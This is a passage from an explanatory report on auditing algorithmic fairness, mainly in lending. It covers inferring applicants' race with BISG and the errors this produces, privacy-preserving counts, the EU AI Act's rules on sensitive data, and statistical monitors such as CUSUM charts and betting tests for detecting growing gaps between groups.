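The lender could also find out how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them. Suppose it approves a random 5% of the people its system would refuse, 22 in group A and 28 in group B. On average, 6 and 4 of them will repay. Each represents 20 refused applicants, so the lender recovers the correct totals of 120 and 80. The method assumes only that the choice is random, but it is expensive because 40 of the 50 loans would default, which also harms the borrowers. With a sample this small, the estimate is also imprecise. The number of repayers in group A could easily have been 3 or 9 by chance instead of 6, which would put the group's estimated true positive rate at 89% or 73%.

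Overrides also reveal what happens to some people below the threshold, but officers choose whom to approve, so these people may not be typical of others with the same scores. The self-employed applicant was a better risk than her score of 0.3 suggested, and treating her as typical of everyone with that score would overstate how many of them would repay. Overrides are more useful where the bank assigns applications to officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others. The lenient officers' approvals then show how some of the applicants whom stricter officers refuse would have behaved.

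### Where group membership comes from

The most direct way to learn an applicant's group is to ask. In the United States, mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but lenders generally may not do so for other kinds of credit (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). As an exception, a lender may invite applicants to volunteer this information solely for checking compliance, on the understanding that it will not affect the decision (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*).

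Voluntary answers can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender asks after telling applicants its decision, and half of the approved applicants in group B answer but only a quarter of the refused ones do. That gives 220 approvals among 360 answers, a selection rate of 61% instead of 44%. If answers in group A do not depend on the decision, group B will appear to have the higher selection rate. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, although some people will still decline for fear of discrimination.

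Another way to obtain group membership is to link the log to records that already contain it. Six southern US states ask voters for their race and keep the answers in their voter files. A lender could match these files to its applicants by name and address. The match leaves out people who have not registered to vote, and it will often fail for those who have recently moved or changed their name.

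When neither is possible, organisations estimate group membership from data they have. The standard method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address. Health researchers developed it, and the federal consumer finance regulator later used it in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes it as the most famous, or infamous, of such methods.

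### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Let r be a person's racial group, s the surname and g the area where the person lives. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The census provides the first term, the share of people with each surname who belong to each group. It does not show where people of each race and surname live, so BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname and area are independent. P(g | r, s) then becomes P(g | r), the share of the whole group that lives in the area, which the census also provides. The denominator is the same for every group and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

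P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all groups r′.

Suppose that 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 30% to group B, and that the applicant's area is home to 0.1% of everyone in group A and 0.4% of everyone in group B. The address is therefore four times as common among B. The two products are

A: 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007

B: 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012

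and the probability of B is 0.0012 / 0.0019, or 63%. The surname alone pointed to A, but the address has tipped the balance.

An extended version, BIFSG, also multiplies each product by the frequency of the person's first name within the group. If this applicant's first name is twice as common in group A as in group B, the probability of B drops to 46%, and a lender that needs a single label for the applicant would change it from B to A.

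The independence assumption often fails, because relatives who share a surname may live near one another. The surname table also covers only names that occur at least 100 times in the census, so for people with rarer names the estimate uses only geography. Many smaller ethnic groups and most other countries have no such table. For these cases, *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write, and corrects for the lists' flaws using data on where each group lives. In tests on US voters, this was about as accurate as ordinary BISG.

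### How estimated membership distorts a disparity

BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, assigns the right race to about 85% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025). The errors in the other 15% may not cancel out, and they can seriously distort a lender's estimate of the racial gap in loan approvals, because a person's address helps to predict both their race and whether they get a loan.

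Chen and colleagues show this with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, so the true selection rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who knows only the addresses can assign each applicant a hard label by choosing the more likely group. This labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B, so the measured gap is 100 points instead of 40.

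The analyst can instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each person in the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. Here that gives exactly 40 points, because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. The table adds two policies under which the lender treats them differently. Under the first, taken from Chen and colleagues, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the low-income one. The second swaps the two groups' rates.

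| Treatment within each neighbourhood | True gap | Gap from hard labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| B favoured by 10 points | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| A favoured by 10 points | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

The last row should worry a regulator most. When the lender favours members of group A over members of group B in the same neighbourhood, the weighted method understates the gap between the groups, because it spreads each neighbourhood's approvals across its residents as if the lender had ignored race there. The method is therefore weakest at detecting what most people would call the clearest kind of discrimination.

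Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' stated race. Hard labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. The size of the error depended heavily on the probability required to assign a label. Raising it from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unlabelled. The public data have no surnames, so the test used addresses alone, and full BISG would probably make fewer mistakes.

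Chasalow and colleagues prove that hard labels always shrink a disparity, which looks like the opposite result. Their proof concerns people in one place and assumes that, among people of the same race there, the outcome does not depend on the name. If 20% of the people labelled A are really B, and 30% of those labelled B are really A, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 5, because each labelled group includes members of the other. The two results are compatible because mislabelling within a place pulls the groups' figures together, while differences between rich and poor places can push them apart. Which effect is larger depends on the data. Chasalow and colleagues also compared the methods on a simpler task, estimating the racial make-up of Florida's voters. Hard labels put the white share 5.8 points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities put them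 1.4 and 0.8 points too low.

Xin and colleagues found both effects in one dataset. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. They then measured racial gaps in premiums twice, first with the voters' stated race and then with hard labels from BIFSG. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver, so the study is a test of the measurement and shows little about what these voters paid. Premiums for Black voters averaged $2.66 a month more than for white voters when measured by stated race, and $3.42 more when measured by the labels. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were slightly smaller with the labels than with stated race.

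Mixing alone would have cut the Black–white gap to $1.71. The labels instead enlarged the gap because mistakes were more common in postcodes whose racial make-up was far from the state average, where premiums also differed. The method labelled 32% of the Black voters in the study "white" and correctly identified only 65%. Headline accuracy can conceal this, since 74% of the people the method labelled Black were Black. The distortion can be larger in real lending decisions. *STRATA* cites a 2024 study by Greenwald and colleagues in which errors in estimated race changed the measured approval gap in small-business lending by up to 43%.

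The errors also depend on sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BIFSG on more than 38 million voters in the six states that record race.

| Share classified correctly | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

Many women take their husband's surname, which reflects his race. Dasanaike used old North Carolina voter files to find the earlier surnames of women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. The method classified only 10.9% of the Hispanic women in this group correctly by their current surname, but 50.6% by their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Leaving out all women who share the surname of a partner of another race removes only about half of the difference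 in accuracy between Asian women and men.

Missing these women biases a disparity estimate only if their outcomes differ from those of other women in their group. Their party support does differ. BIRDiE, a statistical correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and place, nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian women and men. A lender checking its treatment of Asian women faces the same risk if those who marry outside the group have, for example, higher household incomes. Using earlier surnames where available removes much of the bias.

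Kallus and colleagues argue that an organisation with only estimated membership should stop reporting a single figure for the disparity. In general, many different disparities are consistent with the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind will not show which is true. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, under the policy that favours B by 10 points, the lender approves 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood. At least 3 of them must be members of B, because the neighbourhood has only 70 members of A, and as many as 30 could be. The lender also approves 27 people in the low-income neighbourhood, and anywhere from none to all of them could be members of B. B therefore has between 3 and 57 of the 100 approvals, and A has the rest, so the gap is somewhere between 94 points in A's favour and 14 in B's.

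The range narrows when the known facts predict either the group or the decision well. If the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the gap can only be 40 points. In a sample of 14,903 real mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues estimated race from county, income or both. The ranges were wide and all included zero, so the data could not establish that a gap existed. They also studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and estimated race from patients' genes, which were stronger clues. These ranges showed that the model was less likely to recognise a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others.

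### Group totals without individual records

Monitoring requires a count of the group B members the lender approved, but not their identities. Secure computation can add up applicants' answers about group membership without anyone seeing the individual answers. In a simple version, each applicant's device records 1 for a member of group B and 0 for anyone else. It then splits this number into two random-looking parts that add up to it once multiples of 100 are dropped, and sends one part to the lender and the other to an independent organisation.

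| Approved applicant | Secret answer | Lender's part | Independent organisation's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, dropping hundreds | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each organisation adds up its own column and reveals only the total. Together, 24 and 78 make 102, or 2 after dropping the hundred, so two of the three approved applicants belong to group B. Neither organisation can learn anything about an individual from its own column, provided that they do not pool their records. (A real system would use a much larger number than 100, so that the totals cannot wrap around.)

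A published total can still reveal a person's group. If the lender approves only one applicant in a day and publishes that day's count for group B, the count reveals that applicant's group. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each published count. A setting, ε, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the usual noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. That moves the selection rate by about 0.3 points for a group of 1,000 and by 14 points for a group of 20, so the noise reduces accuracy most for the smallest groups.

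Frequent monitoring worsens the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. If the lender publishes a daily count covering the previous 30 days, each applicant appears in 30 counts, and the privacy losses add up to a total ε of 15 in this example. To keep the total at 0.5, the lender would have to add about 30 times as much noise to each count or publish less often.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta has used BISG with added noise to compare the audiences that its housing advertisements reach with those eligible to see them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), an independent review, found that the noise could change the measured differences, and reports evidence from Meta that it increased them on average. An increase makes sense because the measure is a distance between two audiences, and noise can only make identical audiences look different.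 The results were also sensitive to Meta's rule of assigning people a race when its probability exceeds 50%. Protecting users' privacy limited what the reviewers could check, because they received only totals for each advertisement and had to invent data on individual users to test the noise and the 50% rule.

### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process data about race, ethnicity, religion, health and a few other characteristics, known as special categories, unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an ordinary comparison of men and women does not need an exception. At first, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force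 since 27 July, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as a bank that licenses a credit-scoring model, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

The processing has to be "strictly necessary" for finding and correcting bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

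- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
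- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a gives permission without requiring anyone to look for bias. The deletion rule also suits a single investigation better than continuous monitoring. A bank that closes a gap between ethnic groups in spring and then deletes its data on applicants' ethnicity will be unable to compare the groups if the gap returns in autumn, and may have to justify and collect the data again.

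The European Commission had proposed dropping the word "strictly" and requiring only necessity, but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for this in a joint opinion in January, which also called for a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports. Mondaq adds that they supported making the AI Act easier to apply, but not if this weakened people's right to data protection. The wider rules may still change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October on their position on a separate package that would make more personal data available for AI training.

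A list of applicants' ethnicity can leak, or a later manager may be tempted to use it for something else, and people may have good reasons not to share the information. But without it, an organisation cannot see whom it is harming. The preamble to the 2026 regulation addresses this argument, calling bias detection a substantial public interest and giving the example of risk-scoring tools that keep some groups from getting public permits. Xin and colleagues point out that restricting collection in the name of fairness removes the data needed to test for it. A ban on asking about race also often leads organisations to estimate it instead. These estimates are guesses made without people's involvement, and they are wrong more often for some groups than for others.

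Xin and colleagues mention a compromise from UK government work, in which a trusted third party holds the demographic data and makes the comparison, so that an insurer never sees anyone's race. In the EU, this could be difficult for a bank that already holds the data, because Article 4a sets the condition that no other party may have access to it.

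## Detecting a change in disparity with statistical monitors

Once a lender's log links decisions to outcomes and groups, a program can recompute the gap between groups every day. The gap will move even if nothing has changed, because different people apply each day. So a monitor needs a rule for deciding when a wider gap reflects more than chance, and the rule has to stay reliable when the program applies it hundreds of times a year.

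### From decisions to an alarm

Whoever sets up a monitor chooses a window, a metric, a tolerance and a rule. The window determines which decisions count, such as those of the past 30 days. The metric is the measure of disparity the monitor computes from those decisions, and the tolerance is the largest disparity the organisation will accept. The rule sets how strong the evidence must be that the disparity exceeds the tolerance before the monitor alerts anyone.

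FairMon, the tool that Baumeister and colleagues used on the EU's database of content moderation decisions, lets a user write most of this in one line. For equalised odds, they give:

`trigger abs(y_hat.prob(given: g ∧ ¬y) - y_hat.prob(given: ¬g ∧ ¬y)) > ε`

Here y_hat is the system's prediction, y the true outcome and g membership of the group. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The line raises an alarm when the groups' false positive rates differ by more than ε. It covers only half of equalised odds, so the user needs a second line, with y in place of ¬y, for the true positive rates.

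Unless the user specifies a window, FairMon counts every decision since it started, which makes the estimate steady but slow to change. If a lender's gap is zero for 11 months and 12 points in the twelfth, the gap over the whole year is only about one point. Short windows can cause false alarms by picking up routine variation. An alarm based on one day's data could go off at the weekend peaks in the Google Play Store's automated moderation of German content, while a seven-day window would average them out.

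FairMon compares the estimated gap with the tolerance ε even when the estimate is based on very few people. If two groups have the same selection rate of 50%, and each window contains 50 people from each group, a tolerance of 10 points would produce false alarms in more than a quarter of the windows. To reduce this problem, FairMon can add imaginary cases to the count. An older version of its specification for COMPAS, the reoffending tool, starts each group with 100 imaginary reoffenders, 50 of whom the tool flagged. If the tool then flags the first four real reoffenders, the estimated true positive rate is 54 / 104, or 52%, instead of 100%. The imaginary cases also pull the estimates for small groups towards the same value, which can hide a real gap.

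Amazon Web Services' *Bias drift for models in production* describes a more cautious rule, used in a commercial monitoring tool. In its example, the tool checks a disparity every two days against an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. It also calculates a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true disparity, and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. With 50 people in each group, a 95% interval for the gap in selection rates extends about 19 percentage points either way, so the measured gap would have to reach about 29 points to trigger an alarm. This rule prevents most false alarms, but when the groups are small, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of fairness.

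### Sample size and repeated looks

The number of people a monitor needs depends on the size of the gap it has to detect. Suppose the lender wants to notice when group B's true positive rate falls to 75% while group A's stays at 80%. The usual formula for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With 0.80 and 0.75, n is about 1,090. All of these people must be known to be good payers. Since only 40% of group B's applicants would repay, the lender needs about 2,700 applicants from that group, and it has to learn the outcomes even of those it refused. To detect a gap half as large, it needs nearly four times as many people.

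The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest gap that a sample can reliably reveal, which is about 16 points with 100 repayers in each group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculated this figure for each comparison in an audit of clinical risk models that used synthetic patients and covered 16 diseases. The models' error rates differed by 11 points on average between age groups, but the difference was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had so few positive cases that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the detectable gap next to each result, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the model is fair or the sample is too small.

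Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor tests for a gap every week at the 5% level, and the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Pooling each week's data with all earlier data makes successive results more alike, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but the probability of at least one still approaches 100% as testing continues.

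The lender could divide the 5% by 52 and test each week at about the 0.1% level. That keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year below 5%, but it more than doubles the number of people needed each week, from 1,090 to about 2,400 per group. It also treats each week separately, so a small gap that persists for months may never be large enough in any one week to set off the alarm.

### Cumulative-sum charts

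A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. Let S be the measured gap in the latest window, μ₀ its normal value and κ an allowance for ordinary variation. After each window, the chart updates a total, C:

new C = max(0, old C + S − μ₀ − κ)

It raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold, h. The maximum stops C from falling below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot delay a later alarm.

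Suppose a large lender's gap in true positive rates is normally 2 points, with a week-to-week standard deviation of 1.5 points. A standard deviation this small requires about 1,400 known repayers per group each week. To detect a rise to 4 points, the lender sets κ to half the rise (1 point) and h to four standard deviations (6 points).

| Week | Gap | Gap − 2 − 1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
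| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 (alarm) |

None of these weeks is remarkable alone. The alarm comes from several moderately high weeks close together.

The average run length of such a chart is the average time between false alarms, and its detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. If the lender's weekly gaps are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold affects both as follows.

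| Threshold h | Average run length | Average delay for a 2-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 71 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 4.5 points | 280 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 6 points | 1,100 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

A rule that tested each week separately, with the same low false alarm rate as the last row, would take about 27 weeks to detect the same rise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends cumulative sums over window methods because windows are poor at detecting small, gradual shifts. The two methods would differ less for a sudden, much larger change.

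Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, measured the detection delay and the time between false alarms for a chart monitoring a breast cancer detector. When the share of scans the detector classified as negative shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart flagged the shift after 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. *AIM-CU*, a free tool, lets the user set an acceptable rate of false alarms, then calculates the chart's settings and the expected delay.

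KAISEN applies the chart to the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who are uninsured or on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes). Each window held 1,200 synthetic patients. Roy and colleagues took the normal gap from the first eight windows and, from window 20, made the model miss more and more cases in the disadvantaged group. They ran this test 48 times, using three simulated cohorts for each of the 16 diseases.

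| Threshold, in standard deviations | Changes detected | Average delay | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

The delays include only the changes that the chart detected, so they make the stricter thresholds look better than they are. The errors were also unevenly spread across cohorts. At the middle threshold, one cohort produced all 27 false alarms, and another accounted for seven of the eight missed changes. The second cohort had the noisiest baseline, which made the change hardest to detect there. It also had the highest threshold, because the threshold was a multiple of that noise.

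The short baseline probably caused some of the false alarms. The gap varied by about 5 points from window to window, so an average of eight windows could easily be 2 points too low. Because the allowance was only half a point, an error of that size in μ₀ would make the chart's total keep rising even though the gap had not changed. An organisation can reduce this risk with a longer baseline or a larger allowance, but a longer baseline delays the start of monitoring.

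The chart also doesn't show whether the normal gap is acceptable. In KAISEN, the error rates already differed by about 20 points during the baseline period, and the chart treated this difference as normal and subtracted it. A lender that wants to detect unfairness as well as change should set μ₀ to the largest gap it will tolerate, or separately test whether the existing gap is acceptable.

### Testing by betting

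Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that a monitor can check after every decision without inflating the risk of a false alarm. It imagines a sceptic who bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on pairs of applicants, one from each group. After pair t, the wealth K becomes

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ × (Aₜ − Bₜ)]

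Aₜ is 1 if the lender approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and Bₜ is defined the same way for the applicant from group B. The stake, λₜ, lies between −1 and 1, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing the pair. With a stake of 0.24, the first few bets might go like this.

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.24 | 1.24 |
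| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.24 | 1.17 |

If the selection rates are equal, A − B is zero on average, so no choice of stakes can make the sceptic's expected wealth grow. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a sceptic who stops at 20 had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, their expected wealth would be more than the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This 5% limit covers the whole run of bets, however long, so an auditor can check the result after every pair and stop at any time.

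Now return to the lender that approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. In 31.4% of random pairs it approves only the applicant from A, and in 19.4% only the one from B. The logarithm of the sceptic's wealth therefore grows on average by

0.314 × ln 1.24 + 0.194 × ln 0.76 ≈ 0.0143

per pair. Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 210 pairs. Luck makes this vary widely, and about one run in five would need more than 300 pairs. A single test planned in advance, which also looked only for a gap in A's favour, would have the same 80% chance of success with about 210 people per group. In this example, the freedom to look at any time costs roughly 40% more data.

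The stake of 0.24 is close to the best possible for these rates, but the auditor would not know the rates. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results. The stake can become negative, so the test can also detect a gap in group B's favour.

They compared the betting test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. On data about credit defaults, incomes and health insurance, repeating the permutation test on each new batch gave far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted risk of a false alarm with each batch controlled the false alarms while conditions were stable, but this corrected test was usually slower than the betting test. After they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through the census data, even the corrected test sometimes exceeded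 its permitted rate of false alarms, while the betting test stayed within its limit.

A fixed stake can be slow to detect a late change. If the lender treats both groups alike for the first 200 pairs, a sceptic who keeps staking 0.24 will typically lose 95% of the initial wealth and must win it back before the alarm can sound. An adaptive stake stays near zero during such a period and loses much less. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect a gap that opens later, provided the gap then stays above some minimum size. They can offer no guarantee if the gap closes again. A monitor can also start a new bet at every step and add up the wealth from all the bets. Like a CUSUM chart, this kind of monitor limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

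The same method works for true positive rates if the pairs contain only people who would repay. It can also correct for unequal sampling, for example when a lender approves a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and learns outcomes only for those 5%. The sceptic must then make smaller bets to avoid going into debt, so detection takes longer.

### What a monitor can know

A betting test checks whether a gap exists, but estimating the gap's size or predicting its long-run value requires more assumptions about how the system behaves. Researchers in runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, have worked out what a monitor can estimate under each of several assumptions. The table is based on the survey by Cano and colleagues.

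| Assumption | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The gap in decisions so far, but not the long-run gap |
| Approval rates never change | The present and long-run gaps |
| The system moves between a finite number of states that the monitor can see | The chances of each next step, and gaps calculated from them |
| Some states are hidden, but the system has settled into its long-run pattern | The long-run gap, given a limit on how slowly the system forgets its past |
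| Each decision shifts the next approval rate by a known amount | The current gap |

The first row is a proof of impossibility. A lender might reject its first million applicants and approve everyone after that. Nobody could tell this lender from one that will never approve anyone by looking only at those million decisions.

Even when approval rates are constant, the margin of error depends on the monitor's guarantee. With a pointwise guarantee, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value at any one moment, while a uniform guarantee gives a 95% probability that it does so at all moments simultaneously. After 1,000 decisions, Cano and colleagues' formulas give a margin of 4.3 points for a single group's approval rate with the pointwise guarantee and 9.4 points with the uniform one. The narrower margin is enough for an organisation that publishes one annual figure, but an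 organisation that acts whenever the interval leaves its tolerance needs the wider one.

Hidden states can make the data requirements impractically large. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, tested a monitor on a simulated lender with 171 states, most of them hidden from the monitor. Reducing the error to 0.1 would have taken about 4 billion observations for a simple difference between the groups, and about a trillion for demographic parity. After 700 million observations, the monitor's interval still covered every possible gap. The monitor had to allow for a system whose past might affect its behavior for 170,000 steps, and the data it needed grew in proportion to that number. Computing time was not a problem, since an update typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

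Suppose a lender switches, but only rarely, between a generous policy that approves 90% of applicants and a strict one that approves 10%. A monitor designed for a constant approval rate could process 1,000 decisions under the generous policy and estimate with high confidence that the long-run rate is near 90%, when the true rate is 50%. Henzinger and colleagues obtained much narrower intervals when the monitor had access to every state, and they didn't need to know how quickly the influence of the system's past states faded. A deployer can therefore gain more from logging the model version and threshold than from using a more sophisticated formula.

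### Many groups at once

A lender that compares 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a single round, if the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For a betting test with 10 groups, this raises the alarm level from 20 to 200, which takes about 77% longer to reach.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value that is within its limit counts as an alarm, as do all smaller ones. Suppose five groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three groups trigger alarms, while Bonferroni would flag only the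 first. The lender has to tolerate some false alarms, but on average they make up at most 5% of all alarms. Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every week unless the lender also includes the weeks in the number of tests.

The smaller a group is, the larger a gap must be for a test to detect it, and combining characteristics such as race and insurance makes groups smaller. The largest gaps in KAISEN, about 70 points, were between such combined groups. Roy and colleagues did not test these gaps for significance, partly because the smallest group contained only about three positive cases.

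### Choosing a tolerance

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that a fixed tolerance treats a gap among 10 people the same as an equal gap among 10,000. It proposes a significance test instead, under which a gap must be larger to count as a violation in a smaller group. However, the test only checks whether the gap is exactly zero. With a million applicants in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would count as a violation, although few people would consider it unfair.

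It makes more sense to choose a tolerance based on its consequences and then test whether the gap exceeds it. In the lending example, 400 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay, so each 5-point drop in the true positive rate means 20 more people wrongly refused. If the lender thinks it can justify no more than 20, its tolerance is 5 points. Chugg and colleagues include the tolerance in the bet by subtracting it from each difference. The sceptic splits the initial wealth between two bets, one for each direction, and the alarm level doubles to 40. For a true gap of 12 points in selection rates and a tolerance of 5, the alarm would take about 750 pairs instead of 210. The wait would be far longer if the tolerance were just below the gap the organisation most wants to catch.

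The consequences also determine which metric to monitor. Roy and colleagues would monitor missed cases for a sepsis alert, because each hour of delay can lead to deaths. For a score used in conversations about end-of-life care, they would monitor calibration, because doctors and families rely on the probability itself.

### Diagnosing an alarm

An alarm means the measured gap has changed by more than chance would easily explain. The cause may be a fault in the data, a change in who applies or a change in how the system treats similar people. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals investigate each alarm with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians, since no single team sees all the possible causes.

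Data faults are the quickest to check. The lender can count missing and implausible values in each group before and after the gap began to widen, and look for a new model version or a broken data feed on that date. It should also check how it obtained its data on group membership and outcomes, because a new method of estimating race could create a gap without any change in lending.

A gap between groups can appear because the mix of applicants in one group has changed. Suppose a lender's system approves 85% of employed applicants who would repay and 60% of self-employed applicants who would repay, regardless of group. At first, a fifth of the applicants who would repay in each group are self-employed, so both groups have a true positive rate of 80%. If the self-employed share in group B then rises to two-fifths, its rate falls to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60% = 75%. The lender can check whether the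 mix explains the gap by recalculating group B's rate with the old mix. If the gap disappears, the mix explains it, but if the gap remains, the system has probably started to treat similar applicants differently, or the applicants differ in some way that the log does not record.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* builds this adjustment into a CUSUM chart for medical scans. A model estimates, from each patient's age and sex, how likely the AI is to report a finding, and the chart gives more weight to unexpected results. When the chart tests for a doubling of the odds, a finding in a patient with an expected probability of 10% adds 0.60 to the total, while one in a patient with a probability of 60% adds only 0.22. The adjustment should therefore reduce false alarms when a hospital starts to see older patients.

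A gap can be unfair even when the mix explains it. The lender in the example still refuses 40% of self-employed people who would repay, and this now harms group B more. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, also warn that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real differences between groups. If the data come from a selected part of the population, such as approved borrowers, comparisons may be invalid with or without an adjustment, unless the analyst can state how the selection works.

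Automatic diagnosis can also fail without warning. KAISEN includes a test designed to distinguish disparities caused by the model's use of misleading features from those caused by errors in the recorded outcomes. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it the wrong features to examine in 48 cases where the model was the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the outcome records in the other 12. When both causes were present, it identified only one.

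### What data-drift detectors miss

Many organisations already monitor their models for data drift, a change in the distribution of inputs such as income or age. These detectors don't need outcome data and often don't need group membership, so they can react quickly. But a change in disparity may barely affect the data they monitor. For example, if group B makes up 5% of applicants and its average income falls by a tenth, the overall average falls by only about half a percent.

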